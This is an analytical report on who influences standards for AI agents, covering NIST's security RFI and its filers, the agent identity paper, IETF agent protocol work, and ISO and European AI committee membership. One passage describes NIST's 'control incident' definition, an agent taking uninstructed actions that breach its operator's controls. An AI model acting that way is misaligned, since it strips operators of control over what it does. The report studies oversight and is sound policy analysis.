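NIST published its own summary of the responses in May 2026 as report AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). According to its abstract, commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that these threats hinder adoption, and that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

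The abstract does not give the number of commenters or break them down by type, so readers cannot tell from it who agreed. NIST had already raised the point about adoption in its request, where it wrote that security problems could hold back adoption and asked to what extent they did.

### Who the named filers were

The list in Wallsten and Oh Lam allows a rough breakdown. The counts below place each filer by its main business, whatever its comment argued:

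- A company is a developer or vendor if it mainly sells AI, software, computing or network equipment, security services, or technology consulting.
- It is a deployer if it mainly does something else and would chiefly use agents in its own work.
- A group that speaks for member companies is a trade association.

CrowdStrike, a security company, appears twice in the list and counts once. Attachments do not count separately.

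| Type of filer | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or vendor | 37 | Google, OpenAI, Okta, PwC |
| Trade association or business coalition | 13 | TechNet, BSA, American Bankers Association |
| University or university research centre | 5 | Princeton, Wharton |
| Think tank or other non-profit | 5 | Partnership on AI, Competitive Enterprise Institute |
| Deployer | 3 | JPMorgan Chase, Lockheed Martin, Nielsen |
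| Standards body | 2 | OpenID Foundation, Japan's national body for SC 42 |
| Government agency | 1 | California Privacy Protection Agency |
| Consumer or worker group | 0 | |
| Unclear | 5 | Aegis Protocol, 18 Principles of Trust Framework |

Technology sellers and their associations make up 49 of the 71 filers, or 69%. The American Bankers Association, which filed jointly with another banking group, is the only trade association on the list that mainly represents deployers. It is one of four filers on the deployers' side, about 6%, along with JPMorgan Chase, Lockheed Martin and Nielsen. The list contains no hospital, school or hotel. The Consumer Technology Association represents companies that make and sell electronics, not consumers.

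Some of these placements are debatable. Amazon is a large retailer as well as a cloud company, and PwC and Boston Consulting Group both use agents and advise on them. Moving the four consultancies and government contractors (PwC, Boston Consulting Group, Booz Allen Hamilton and Leidos) to the deployers' side would raise the deployers' share to 11%. Under any reasonable categorisation, none of these organisations is a consumer organisation or a trade union.

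The list is also a selection, and it leaves out filers that had plenty to say, including the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy. Both published their answers, as the Future of Life Institute's *NIST RFI Response* and CNAS's *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026). The Computing Research Association, which represents more than 270 North American research organisations, sent *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information*, written by Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026).

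The Integrity Institute's *Response to CAISI Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* and the Box Commons comment are also missing, as are the two industry coalitions named in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.

Including these seven lowers the share of technology sellers and their associations from 69% to about 65%, so the list seems to understate non-profits and researchers a little. The larger uncertainty is the 400 or more submissions that nobody has publicly sorted, some of which may come from people not represented among the named filers. The comments are public, so a few people could sort them within weeks.

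NIST explicitly invited deployers to comment, but few did. One likely reason is the staff time required. A security vendor can treat writing a comment as part of its product work, while a hospital has to take someone off another job to do it. Deployers may also expect their suppliers to comment on their behalf.

### Where interests showed

The most common position in the docket was that NIST should extend its existing guidance to agents rather than build a separate framework. Wallsten and Oh Lam find it in filings from Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and several others. These filers want NIST to publish "overlays" or "profiles", which explain how existing security controls apply to a particular technology. This approach is easier for companies that already follow NIST's catalogue of controls, since others would have to learn the catalogue before they could use an overlay or profile.

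ACT, also called the App Association, represents app makers, many of them small. It warned NIST not to assume "hyperscale" capacity, meaning the computing power and staff of the largest cloud companies, because guidance built on that assumption could lock out small developers. ACT differed from the larger technology associations on this point but joined them in asking for voluntary guidance. Wallsten and Oh Lam say ACT was the only filer to raise the effect on competition directly.

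Filers also differed over how firm the guidance should be. CCIA (2026), an association of computer and communications companies, warned that overly prescriptive or blanket rules could hold back useful agents without meaningfully improving privacy or security. Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs systems that are 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, and contrasted this with today's agents. Voluntary guidance with demanding tests for dangerous uses could satisfy both. But a vendor's product can fail a reliability threshold, which is probably why vendors' associations do not ask for one.

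*FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers set up, asks CAISI to develop rigorous ways to test agents and suggests that NIST fund research into resistance to prompt injection. Developers would benefit from both, and the public would pay for them, but independent tests would also help buyers, such as a bank comparing two agents.

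Many companies recommended something close to what they sell. GoDaddy, which registers internet domain names, proposed a naming service that ties agents to domains. Okta, which sells identity software, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities". Docusign, which sells electronic signatures and contract software, described an agent that renews a $1 million contract with no human checkpoint. Elastic, which sells monitoring tools, proposed an "Agentic SOC", a security operations centre that learns how agents normally behave and isolates suspicious ones. These companies know their fields well, and each proposal may be sound. But no vendor had an obvious reason to suggest how a hotel could manage fewer credentials or turn agents away more cheaply.

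Deployers and vendors shared some requests. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the banking groups, BSA and TechNet filed recommendations that included reference implementations (working examples that others can copy) and a guide to how new guidance fits with NIST's existing publications. A small bank would gain more from a working example than a large vendor would, because it has fewer engineers to build its own.

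### Does a fragmented market prevent capture?

Wallsten and Oh Lam take ACT's concern seriously but do not think it is a major problem at present. They argue that the structure of the market makes capture unlikely. The comments came from firms at many layers of the technology, including suppliers of models, cloud hosting, identity checks, monitoring, and the sealed-off environments where agents run. No layer is so concentrated that a single firm could define the framework to suit its own preferences. Firms in different layers are also likely to notice and oppose proposals that favour someone else.

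This is a good argument against domination by one company, and the docket supports it, since filers proposed several approaches to identity and none dominated. It is a weaker argument about vendors as a whole, because competing companies can still share an interest in voluntary guidance, or in leaving the cost of an agent's mistakes with the deployer or the customer. The trade associations agreed that guidance should be voluntary. The layers are also less separate than the argument suggests, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft each sell models, cloud hosting and identity services.

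Wallsten and Oh Lam caution that if NIST chose one firm's identity design, that firm would gain a lasting advantage and the standard could become a barrier to entry. They say the same could happen with certification schemes and any compulsory "enforcement layer", meaning software outside the model that uses fixed rules to block forbidden actions.

The caveat applies to much of the docket. Their list of the most repeated requests includes both a fixed enforcement layer and agent identity with limited credentials. If NIST adopted either, the effect on competition would depend on the design details, where a firm with engineers to spare can contribute the most. They do not predict whether agent standards will help or harm competition, but they recommend that NIST examine the question directly, since most filers wrote about threats and controls instead.

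### What NIST owes the people who replied

People who answer an RFI have fewer rights than people who comment on a proposed rule, because notice-and-comment requirements do not apply to RFIs. An RFI contains no proposed wording for commenters to object to and no decision that a court could overturn.

NIST promised to consider all relevant comments that arrived on time, but said only that responses "may inform" its work. It can usually issue voluntary guidelines without another round of comments, because they do not bind the public and the Administrative Procedure Act exempts general statements of policy from notice and comment. The agency often publishes drafts for comment anyway.

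The process helps commenters too, because an RFI comes before officials have settled on an approach and a useful reply can be short. It also makes early lobbying public, unlike the EPA's contacts with industry before it proposed its air toxics rules. NIST's docket shows what companies asked for at a similar stage, but not any meetings they had with officials.

Influence is harder to measure without a draft. Carpenter and colleagues' phrase matching, for example, needs the text of a proposal, which an RFI does not have.

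Companies may have influenced the definition of an incident. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing definitions, including those in its incident response guide, do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA defined a new kind of event, a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's policies or controls. The definition does not require a break-in, so it can cover an agent that went beyond its instructions on a system it had permission to use. This resembles what the two companies wanted, but it is weak evidence that they caused it, because officials had watched the same incidents and could have reached the same conclusion separately.

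The new definition also reflects the operator's point of view. An agent that wrongly cancels hundreds of guests' rooms while following its operator's instructions has not had a control incident. The ten practices include coordination with affected parties, but they apply when an agent breaks its operator's rules, not when it harms someone else.

### The identity paper drew more replies

In February 2026 another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), published its concept paper on agent identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes the centre's task as solving businesses' most pressing cybersecurity problems with commercially available technology. In it, the centre asks whether it should run a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents.

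NIST's paper on agent identity received over 600 formal responses "from across industry", according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk by one of the paper's co-authors. That is probably more than the security RFI received, though the subject was narrower. The figure has no breakdown, and "across industry" could include both vendors and banks. People emailed these comments, which makes them harder for outsiders to sort than those in the security docket.

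*Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post by Fisher and Galluzzo, draws on the comments and shows where the project is heading. They argue that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them, instead of borrowed passwords. For use inside companies, they point to existing protocols such as OAuth 2.0, which lets someone grant a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. They also share the concern about prompt fatigue raised in the IETF post.

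Consumer uses are harder, according to the paper. A company has little control over the agent a customer brings, and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer if the two share a password. Work on credentials that would tie a consumer's agent to its user is still at an early stage. The paper concludes that people will go on sharing passwords unless the secure option is also easy. This takes account of consumers, but it starts from the companies' problem. A guesthouse owner has a different problem, since an agent can identify itself correctly and still be unwelcome.

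The post's position is close to what identity vendors requested in the security docket, including the term "first-class" for agents' identities. According to the post, vendors and the companies that buy from them agree on this point. Shared vocabulary in a small field proves little about who persuaded whom, and giving each agent its own credential is sensible advice whoever first proposed it. The influence of particular firms will be easier to see when NIST chooses between competing designs.

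NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously instead of setting a deadline, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Anyone can ask to join the centre's "community of interest", which it says often includes everyday users of security technology. Galluzzo's talk, scheduled for 10 November 2026, was to explain how the feedback had shaped a planned demonstration project.

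With a rolling process, a small organisation doesn't have to notice a deadline in time, but whoever can keep following the process has an advantage. Several of the first replies under the blog post came from people who described their own companies' identity products.

### The listening sessions went looking for deployers

CAISI approached deployers more directly through listening sessions. NIST's *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption* announced online workshops in April 2026 for health care, financial services and education. Two of these sectors are almost absent from the named filers on the security docket, where universities filed as researchers rather than as schools that use agents.

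Applying took much less work than answering a set of 24 technical questions. An organisation had to send its contact details and no more than one page on what stopped it from adopting AI, with reference to a common use. A hospital's purchasing manager could write that page in an afternoon. ANSI's *Help Shape AI Adoption in Healthcare, Finance, and Education* (2026) gave a deadline of 20 March, which NIST later moved to 31 March.

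However, NIST chose who could join the sessions. It said that places were limited and that it aimed to hear from "a reasonable range" of stakeholders, and it especially encouraged experts in buying, evaluating and integrating AI systems. In a hospital, these are the people who know whether a product works with the records system. A nurse who has to correct an agent's notes, or a patient whose appointment it moved, would need the hospital to mention their problem. Anyone can read the filings on the docket, but NIST's page on the sessions lists no participants or findings. On 9 April, NIST still said there that staff were reviewing the submissions.

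Officials described similar work at a Washington conference in May. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) reported that one CAISI project aimed to reduce barriers to using agents in the three sectors. Stevie Bergman, who heads applied systems at the centre, said adopters need to be able to judge which system is best for their purposes. That would help a school choose between two tutoring agents, but it would not give the school a say, as a standard could, in what either agent logs about its pupils.

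## Who does the work at the IETF?

Anyone can subscribe to an IETF mailing list, read its archive or submit a proposal, whereas NIST chose who could join its listening sessions. The IETF calls these proposals Internet-Drafts, and the ones that pass review become RFCs, the numbered documents in which it publishes its standards. A guesthouse owner who dislikes a draft on agent payments has the same formal right to object as an engineer at Cisco, but Cisco pays its engineer for the time it takes to object effectively.

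### What it costs to take part

IETF participants have a lot to follow. In 2025, people sent 143,903 messages to its mailing lists, or nearly 400 a day, according to IETF figures. The IETF had 138 active working groups and held 258 online meetings between its three main meetings.

Standards also take longer than they used to. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021) analysed 8,711 RFCs and 2.4 million emails in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, and found that RFCs published in 2020 had taken an average of 1,170 days from first draft to publication, up from 469 in 2001. Recent RFCs also go through more versions and depend on more earlier documents, so a newcomer has more to read before commenting.

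Travel adds to the cost. The engineers who proposed the work on agent communication held side meetings in Madrid and Montreal in 2025, and the subject came up again in Shenzhen, Vienna and San Francisco in 2026. Attending each meeting in person meant five trips in sixteen months. In-person registration costs several hundred dollars before flights and hotels. Attending remotely is cheaper, and the IETF waives the fee for remote participants who cannot afford it. About 43% of the 4,662 registrations in 2025 were remote.

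Employers provide support as well as money. For the IETF's *Report on Experience of Women Participating in the Internet Engineering Task Force* (2023), Merike Kaeo interviewed 31 women about their time there. Everyone who had a good first impression credited colleagues who supported her, for example by commenting constructively on her emails or showing her around her first meeting. Some large companies have a rule that "no one goes alone". Other women said they needed several years to find the nerve to speak. Several interviewees said that people who contributed on policy or civil society matters had to defend their positions and did not feel that others valued their views.

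Kaeo's interviewees were all women and mostly volunteers, so the report cannot show how common these experiences are. Some called the IETF a meritocracy once they had gained confidence, and many praised senior participants for being generous with their time. But if a consumer group sends only one person, that person has no colleagues there to provide that early support.

### Who takes part

In the IETF's 2025 annual community survey, 53.3% of respondents came from business, 22.2% from academia, 9.2% from civil society and 8.3% from government. Men made up 80.6% and women 9.3%. Europe accounted for 40.6% of respondents, North America for 35.9%, Asia for 11.2%, and Africa and Latin America for just over 3% each.

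These figures describe the survey respondents, who may differ from the 8,590 people who took part in IETF activity that year. A long-standing participant who cares about the institution is probably more likely to fill in its survey than someone whose employer sent them to a single meeting. The "business" category also combines companies that sell agents with those that use them, such as banks, so the survey cannot show how many deployers take part.

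Region is also a poor guide to whose interests people represent. Two of the Huawei engineers who presented in Vienna work for the company's Canadian subsidiary, so a survey by location would presumably count them as North American.

Participation records don't depend on who answers a survey. *Two decades of IETF affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, 2025) uses meeting records, drafts, RFCs and emails to study 73,764 people and 6,940 organisations between 2001 and 2023. According to their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues could link only 30,096 of the people, or 40.8%, to an organisation. Many of the others probably only sent emails, which doesn't require stating an affiliation.

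The number of organisations taking part has stayed stable, but fewer of them now write drafts and RFCs. The number of individuals has fallen, despite a recent rise in some forms of participation. Zhang and colleagues describe the concentration of activity among organisations as very roughly stable. They also found a shift from North American organisations towards European and Asian ones.

Employers seem to matter even though people formally take part as individuals. People became more active for a short time after changing affiliation. These changes were also associated with a higher chance that an RFC was published, although publication took longer. New employers may provide time and support, but people who change jobs may also differ from those who stay.

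McQuistin and colleagues found that Huawei and Google had gained influence at the IETF by 2020, while Nokia and Microsoft had lost it. Africa and South America had few RFC authors relative to their populations.

### Attending, writing and leading

Of the 8,590 participants in 2025, 4,457 posted to a mailing list and 3,112 were authors of a draft. The IETF counts people by email address, so someone with two addresses may appear twice.

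Writing a draft gives its author an early advantage, because the draft settles which problem the group discusses and supplies the first wording. Anyone who disagrees has to argue for a change. Posting a draft is easy. *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026), which proposes a way to check whom an agent acts for, lists a personal email address and no organisation. But a working group has to adopt a draft before it can become an IETF standard, and most drafts never get that far. In 2025, people submitted 3,274 drafts and the IETF published 208 RFCs.

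Working group chairs run the meetings and declare rough consensus. Area directors choose the chairs and together approve new working groups and finished standards. A committee selects the area directors. Its ten voting members are drawn by lot from experienced participants, and no more than two may share an employer, which limits any one company's hold on appointments. But an area director's job takes up much of a working week, so few people can do it unless an employer or client pays for the time.

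The chairs' judgement matters because counting hands would favour companies that send many people. Pete Resnick's RFC 7282 (2014), a guide to consensus at the IETF, explains that a hundred people in favour and five against may not amount to consensus if nobody has answered the objections of the five. A guesthouse owner with a good technical objection should therefore be able to hold up a proposal that large companies support. But the owner has to know about the proposal and state the objection in terms the group recognises as technical.

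### The agent work in 2026

The IETF brought its scattered discussions of agents together in Shenzhen on 18 March 2026, at a "Birds of a Feather" session, which it uses to explore whether a subject is ready for new work. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* describes the session's purpose as summarising what the IETF and other bodies were already doing and identifying work the IETF could take on. The session was not meant to create a working group.

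Cullen Jennings and three others presented a proposal at the IETF. *AI Protocols* (Jennings, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026), their slide deck, listed four subjects: how agents call services, how they maintain a session, how to limit their access, and "Human in the Loop". By June the proposal had become a formal request to create a working group called agentproto. The request covers long-lived sessions and a broader framework for combining protocols, but it does not list human involvement as a separate subject. Human involvement was still part of what the proposers presented in July, when one of their six patterns was a long task with an authorization checkpoint.

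The people who proposed and presented this work came mostly from companies that make network equipment or run networks and cloud services:

| Role | People | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Proposers of agentproto, June | 9 | Huawei (3), Cisco (2), Alibaba, China Mobile, Nokia; one not listed |
| Presenters at the agentproto session, 23 July | 8 | Huawei (3), Cisco (2), Alibaba, China Mobile, Nokia |
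| Presenters of the problem and use cases at the agent discovery session, 21 July | 2 | Huawei, China Mobile |
| Chairs of the agentproto session | 2 | Not listed |

Jonathan Rosenberg, the proposer without a listed employer, has been chief technology officer of Five9, which sells call-centre software. The chairs were Orie Steele and Leslie Daigle, a former chair of the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which advises the IETF on long-term direction.

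Some of the same people are involved in several IETF efforts on agents. Arashmid Akhavain of Huawei and Kehan Yao of China Mobile, both agentproto proposers, also gave the presentations on agent discovery listed in IETF's *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities (DAWN)* (2026). *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)* (Yao, Liu and Krishnan, 2026), a draft dated four days before the agentproto session, lists authors at China Mobile, Alibaba Cloud and Cisco. Some of this overlap is normal in standards work, because someone has to write the documents and the people who do so understand the neighbouring subjects. China Mobile could count as a deployer as well as a seller of services. But the agentproto proposers included no bank, hospital, shop or consumer organisation, and no one from Anthropic or Google, which created MCP and A2A respectively.

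In Vienna, participants agreed by 158 to 30 that the IETF was the right place for the work and backed forming a group, but they rejected the proposers' initial scope and split 92 to 58 over the planned documents, with 49 offering no opinion. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the presenters, warned against confusing whether the scope was correct with whether it was complete.

Several speakers wanted a smaller scope. Stephen Farrell, an academic at Trinity College Dublin, worried that nobody had shown that agents could safely pass along the complicated authorization information, and he suggested waiting until others had a working example. Ted Hardie, a former IAB chair, proposed rewriting the charter around how context moves between parties. Individuals with no stake in the proposal can therefore change its direction, which is some evidence that vendors don't simply get their way. But Farrell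 and Hardie have spent many years at the IETF and knew how to raise objections that the room would take seriously.

Some participants raised the concerns of people who were not there. Altanai Bisht objected to leaving agents' behavioural security out of scope, and wanted the protocol to provide signals that could help applications detect fake calls. Dan Druta asked for wording to reassure the people who build and operate systems that they would not have to replace their existing ones. Thomas Hardjono asked whether the framework would help assign legal liability for agents, and said the American Bar Association was interested. These comments appear in the draft IETF minutes, which Steele compiled with an AI agent from human notes, the chat log and the slides. The minutes do not show whether any of these comments changed the charter.

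Deployers could still benefit from a protocol that these companies write. Suhas Nandakumar, speaking as an implementer, described dozens of agent frameworks that each need custom connections to the others. A shared protocol would save deployers some of that work and make it easier for them to switch suppliers. But Santosh Pallagatti asked why the communities behind MCP and A2A, now at the Linux Foundation, would rebuild on a new IETF layer. If they don't rebuild, representation at the IETF will matter less than how the foundation governs those protocols.

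The agent discovery group moved ahead first. By 22 October the IETF had approved its charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), which covers how software finds out that an agent exists, how to reach it and what it offers. One example is finding all the agents in a shop. The charter leaves out identity management and most questions of trust, which may matter more to a shopkeeper.

It is harder to tell whether the IETF had formally chartered agentproto by the end of the San Francisco meeting on 20 November. The IETF's page for agentproto had no charter in early July. The discovery group's charter later named agentproto among the working groups it would coordinate with, and the agenda for November's session on audit records listed it as related work, but neither document shows whether it had been chartered.

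### Can a stated priority replace presence?

IETF participants are supposed to look after the interests of people who do not attend. RFC 8890, *The Internet is for End Users* (2020), written by Mark Nottingham, sets out the IAB's view that when the interests of end users conflict with those of other parties, IETF decisions should favour end users. The document is advisory and creates no procedure for users to appeal.

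RFC 8890 defines end users as the people whose activities IETF standards are meant to support, sometimes indirectly. For a protocol that manages routers, for example, the end users are the people on the network, not the router's administrator. It also recognises that standards can affect people who are not using a system, such as someone in a photograph that software processes. On this reading, a hotel receptionist who has to fix an agent's double booking deserves consideration even if she never uses an agent.

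A stated priority can protect people who don't participate when those who do already understand the harm. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance in 2013, the IETF declared pervasive monitoring an attack that its protocols should mitigate where possible. This didn't require ordinary users to attend in large numbers, because engineers understood the threat and had the tools to respond. The priority can also count against deployers, as in the dispute over the encryption protocol TLS 1.3, when banks and other companies wanted to keep inspecting traffic on their own networks.

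The principle is less useful when nobody in the room knows about a problem. An engineer who travels often knows how annoying it is to approve ten payment requests in a row, but may never have worked at a reception desk. RFC 8890 acknowledges that the IETF has no special insight into what is good for end users, and that deferring to them in principle is not enough. It says participants should consult affected communities, and should go to them instead of expecting them to come to the IETF.

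Agents also create conflicts between end users. A traveller may want an agent that can contact every guesthouse in a city, while a guesthouse owner wants fewer automated enquiries. RFC 8890 asks the IETF to consider both people. In such cases it advises minimising harm, which requires knowing how much each option would harm the owner.

November's audit session is a small example of how user interests reach an IETF agenda. The IETF set aside five of the session's 90 minutes for an end-user use case, with Rosenberg, the agentproto proposer, as presenter, and half an hour for open discussion. An experienced engineer can describe a user's problem well, but he could not report what a particular group of customers had asked for unless someone had consulted them. The draft minutes from Vienna don't mention RFC 8890, although Nottingham took part in the chat and asked why the proposed functions belonged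 in a protocol at all.

### When publishers came to the IETF

Work on AI crawlers shows that affected parties do take part when they have enough at stake. AI companies collect training data with crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. Publishers objected to losing control of their work, and many wanted a standard way to state how AI systems may use it.

The IAB held a workshop on the subject in Washington in September 2024. Attendees came from the BBC, the Financial Times and News Corp, from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and from non-profits such as Creative Commons. In January 2025 the IETF chartered a working group called AI Preferences, or AIPREF, to write a shared vocabulary for these preferences and a way to attach them to web content.

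People outside the AI industry also edited drafts. Paul Keller of Open Future, a European non-profit, became an editor of the vocabulary draft alongside Martin Thomson of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. A Google employee co-edited the companion draft on attaching preferences to content. Publishers and their allies could therefore argue about the definitions while the group was still writing them, as the agentproto proposers did with their own.

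The group missed its charter's August 2025 target for finishing both documents as participants disagreed over which uses of content the vocabulary should distinguish. The charter left out technical enforcement, so a crawler could read a publisher's preference and ignore it. Publishers gained a say in what the signal means, but its effect depends on the law and on crawler companies' willingness to comply.

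Unlike most people affected by agents, large publishers could point to a specific loss and already employed lawyers and technical staff who could follow the work. European copyright law gave them another reason to attend. It lets rights holders opt out of some text and data mining by machine-readable means, and a standard format could make that right easier to use. The receptionist and the guesthouse owner have smaller losses, spread over many businesses, and no comparable right that depends on an IETF format.

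In October 2025, IESG's *WG Action* (2025) announced Web Bot Auth, an IETF group developing ways for websites to verify which automated visitor is contacting them. A guesthouse could use this to block a particular company's agent if its website software supports the standard. Large hosting and security firms are likely to build that support first, and their customers will depend on the controls those firms choose to offer.

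## Who sits on the ISO and European AI committees?

Countries hold the deciding votes on the ISO and European AI committees, so anyone else usually has to persuade a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or BSI in Britain. At the IETF, by contrast, one person with a good technical objection can hold up a draft.

### A logging standard from proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 24970 is a draft standard on how AI systems should log events. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee, leads the project, and JTC 21, the European committee, is following it for use in Europe. If an agent books the wrong hotel, a standard like this could determine what the log contains.

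At SC 42, a project usually starts with a proposal from a national body. The other national members vote on it, and at least five must promise to supply experts. A company that wants a standard therefore needs its national body's support, and it can offer one of its own engineers to edit the text.

A working group then writes the draft. National bodies appoint the members, who speak as individual experts and work by consensus under a convenor. Companies have their most direct influence at this stage because their employees propose the wording. *Generative AI and international standardization* notes that a committee's chair and secretary have a duty to reach out to missing groups. A consumer group can join through its national body or through an international organisation with liaison status. Such an organisation can send experts and comment but cannot vote.

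National bodies comment on the finished draft and then vote on it. SC 42's ballot on guidance for human oversight of AI ran for 12 weeks, from 24 November 2025 to 16 February 2026. If the committee makes technical changes after this ballot, a final vote follows before publication.

JTC 21 goes through similar stages, but the European Commission is also involved. The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in 2023 and amended the request in 2025. It reviews drafts before the public enquiry, when anyone in a member country can comment, and again before citing a finished standard in the Official Journal. Member states and the European Parliament can object after a standard is cited.

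| Stage at JTC 21 | Company | National delegation | Consumer or worker body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's request | Can lobby the Commission | Its government votes on the request | The Commission consults it |
| Drafting in a working group | Sends employees through a national body | Nominates experts | Sends its own experts |
| Public enquiry | Comments through a national body | Comments and votes | Comments and can publish an opinion |
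| Formal vote | Argues its case in the national committee | Votes | Comments and can publish an opinion |
| Citation in the Official Journal | Can lobby the Commission | Its government can object | Has no formal role |

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC shortened this route for AI. They allowed small groups to finish the most delayed drafts, and allowed a standard to be published after a successful enquiry without a separate formal vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission supported the boards' efforts to speed up the work. Companies need the standards soon, but skipping the formal vote removes one of the last opportunities for outsiders to object.

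### Who pays and who votes

In most countries, an organisation pays a membership fee to join its national standards body. Experts or their employers also pay for travel and working time. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) describes this as "pay to play" in CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), slides from a training event for committee officers. A manufacturer can expect a return on these costs because it needs to comply with the standards to sell its products, whereas a trade union gets no such return.

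EU law gives four organisations, known as Annex III organisations, a guaranteed place in European standards work, and EU grants cover part of their costs. They are ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards for small firms. They have the same rights as other experts in the working groups, but in the full committee they are observers and cannot vote.

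They can also publish an opinion for or against a draft. National bodies see the opinion while voting, but it does not count towards the result. ETUC calls this right "nice to have" but with "limited teeth", and rarely uses it. To change a vote, it would have to persuade national bodies one by one, but it does not have an expert in each of the 34 member countries.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff overseeing all its standards work, which ranges from face masks to wind turbines, and 14 to 17 experts on technical committees. It joins a project only if the work directly affects workers, it has someone with the expertise, and it has the resources to take part for several years.

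None of the four has an automatic seat at ISO, so a consumer expert can help write a European standard without having had access to the international text it is based on.

### Why the national stage matters

*The New Global Rulers* (2011), by political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, explains why firms from some countries have more influence at ISO and IEC. Drafts become harder to change as they advance, so firms benefit from learning about a project and stating their preferences early. For that to happen, news from the international committee has to reach the firms, and their preferences have to be combined into one national position and sent back to the committee.

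Büthe and Mattli argue that countries with a single, well-organised national system are better at representing their interests in international standard-setting than countries where many standards organisations compete. Germany has DIN at the centre of its system. In the United States, ANSI coordinates hundreds of independent standards developers, many with few ties to ISO.

In surveys of firms in the United States and western Europe, European firms generally reported learning about new international projects earlier than American firms did, and having more success in getting drafts changed. The size of the American economy did not make up for the poor fit between the American standards system and the international one.

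These surveys relied on firms' own accounts of their success, and they covered older industries, not AI. A large American AI company can also avoid the problem by joining European national bodies through its subsidiaries there. The theory may therefore fit medium-sized firms better, since they can rely on only one national body.

The surveys asked firms, but consumer groups and hospitals also depend on the national "mirror committee" that Small Business Standards (2024) describes. If that committee rejects an argument, it may never reach other countries.

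The available figures suggest that companies are the largest group in several of these national committees. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that the corporate share of the national AI committees was 56% in France, 50% in Britain and 58% in the Netherlands (Kroet, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). It also found that two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society.

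### Poorer countries

Around three-quarters of ISO's members are from developing countries, but most of them play little part in running its committees. Germany, the United States, Japan, Britain, France and China hold well over half of the secretariats, which organise the committees' work. ANSI, the US standards body, holds the secretariat of SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI.

Some of the poorest countries have a form of ISO membership that gives them no vote on drafts. If Kenya and Germany were both participating members of a committee, their votes would count equally. But countries vote after others have chosen the subject and written the text. To influence those earlier decisions, a country needs experts with the time to attend working groups. Its engineers may work for companies or universities that cannot spare them.

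In the 1990s, political scientist Jennifer Clapp studied who took part in drafting ISO 14000, a family of environmental management standards. She found that developing countries had little part in it, although their exporters would come under pressure to comply. The study is old and covers another field, so it cannot show how SC 42 works today.

Trade law makes this more important because a World Trade Organization agreement generally requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. A country that later wants its own rules for AI agents may have to explain why it departed from an SC 42 standard.

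Non-European countries have no vote in JTC 21. Observers from Japan and Canada attended its November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen, which had around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, according to the ETUC newsletter. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, so about a dozen member countries seem to have had nobody there.

### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, compiled its own list in January 2025 for Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*. It identified 143 people:

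| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies made up 55% of the members. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European firms had one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee.

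The researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and added people whom others had named in posts about the committee. They also used online profiles for talks and conferences. They could not confirm everyone's membership, and some members do not mention theirs online. Several people involved in the process told them the list seemed accurate.

Corporate Europe Observatory could be overstating the share of consultants on the committee, although the bias might be small. It sees no reason to think that some groups report their membership more than others, but this is doubtful because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has a commercial reason to advertise a seat, while a civil servant may have none.

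The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that the committee had more than 200 registered experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory had identified at most about 70% of them. The Commission did not dispute that industry was in the majority. It called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards, which it said need industry's input. It added that more civil society experts were taking part than in work on other safety rules.

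The European Commission gave a different account in February 2026, when it answered an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It still had no official statistics, but it cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025, which indicated that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

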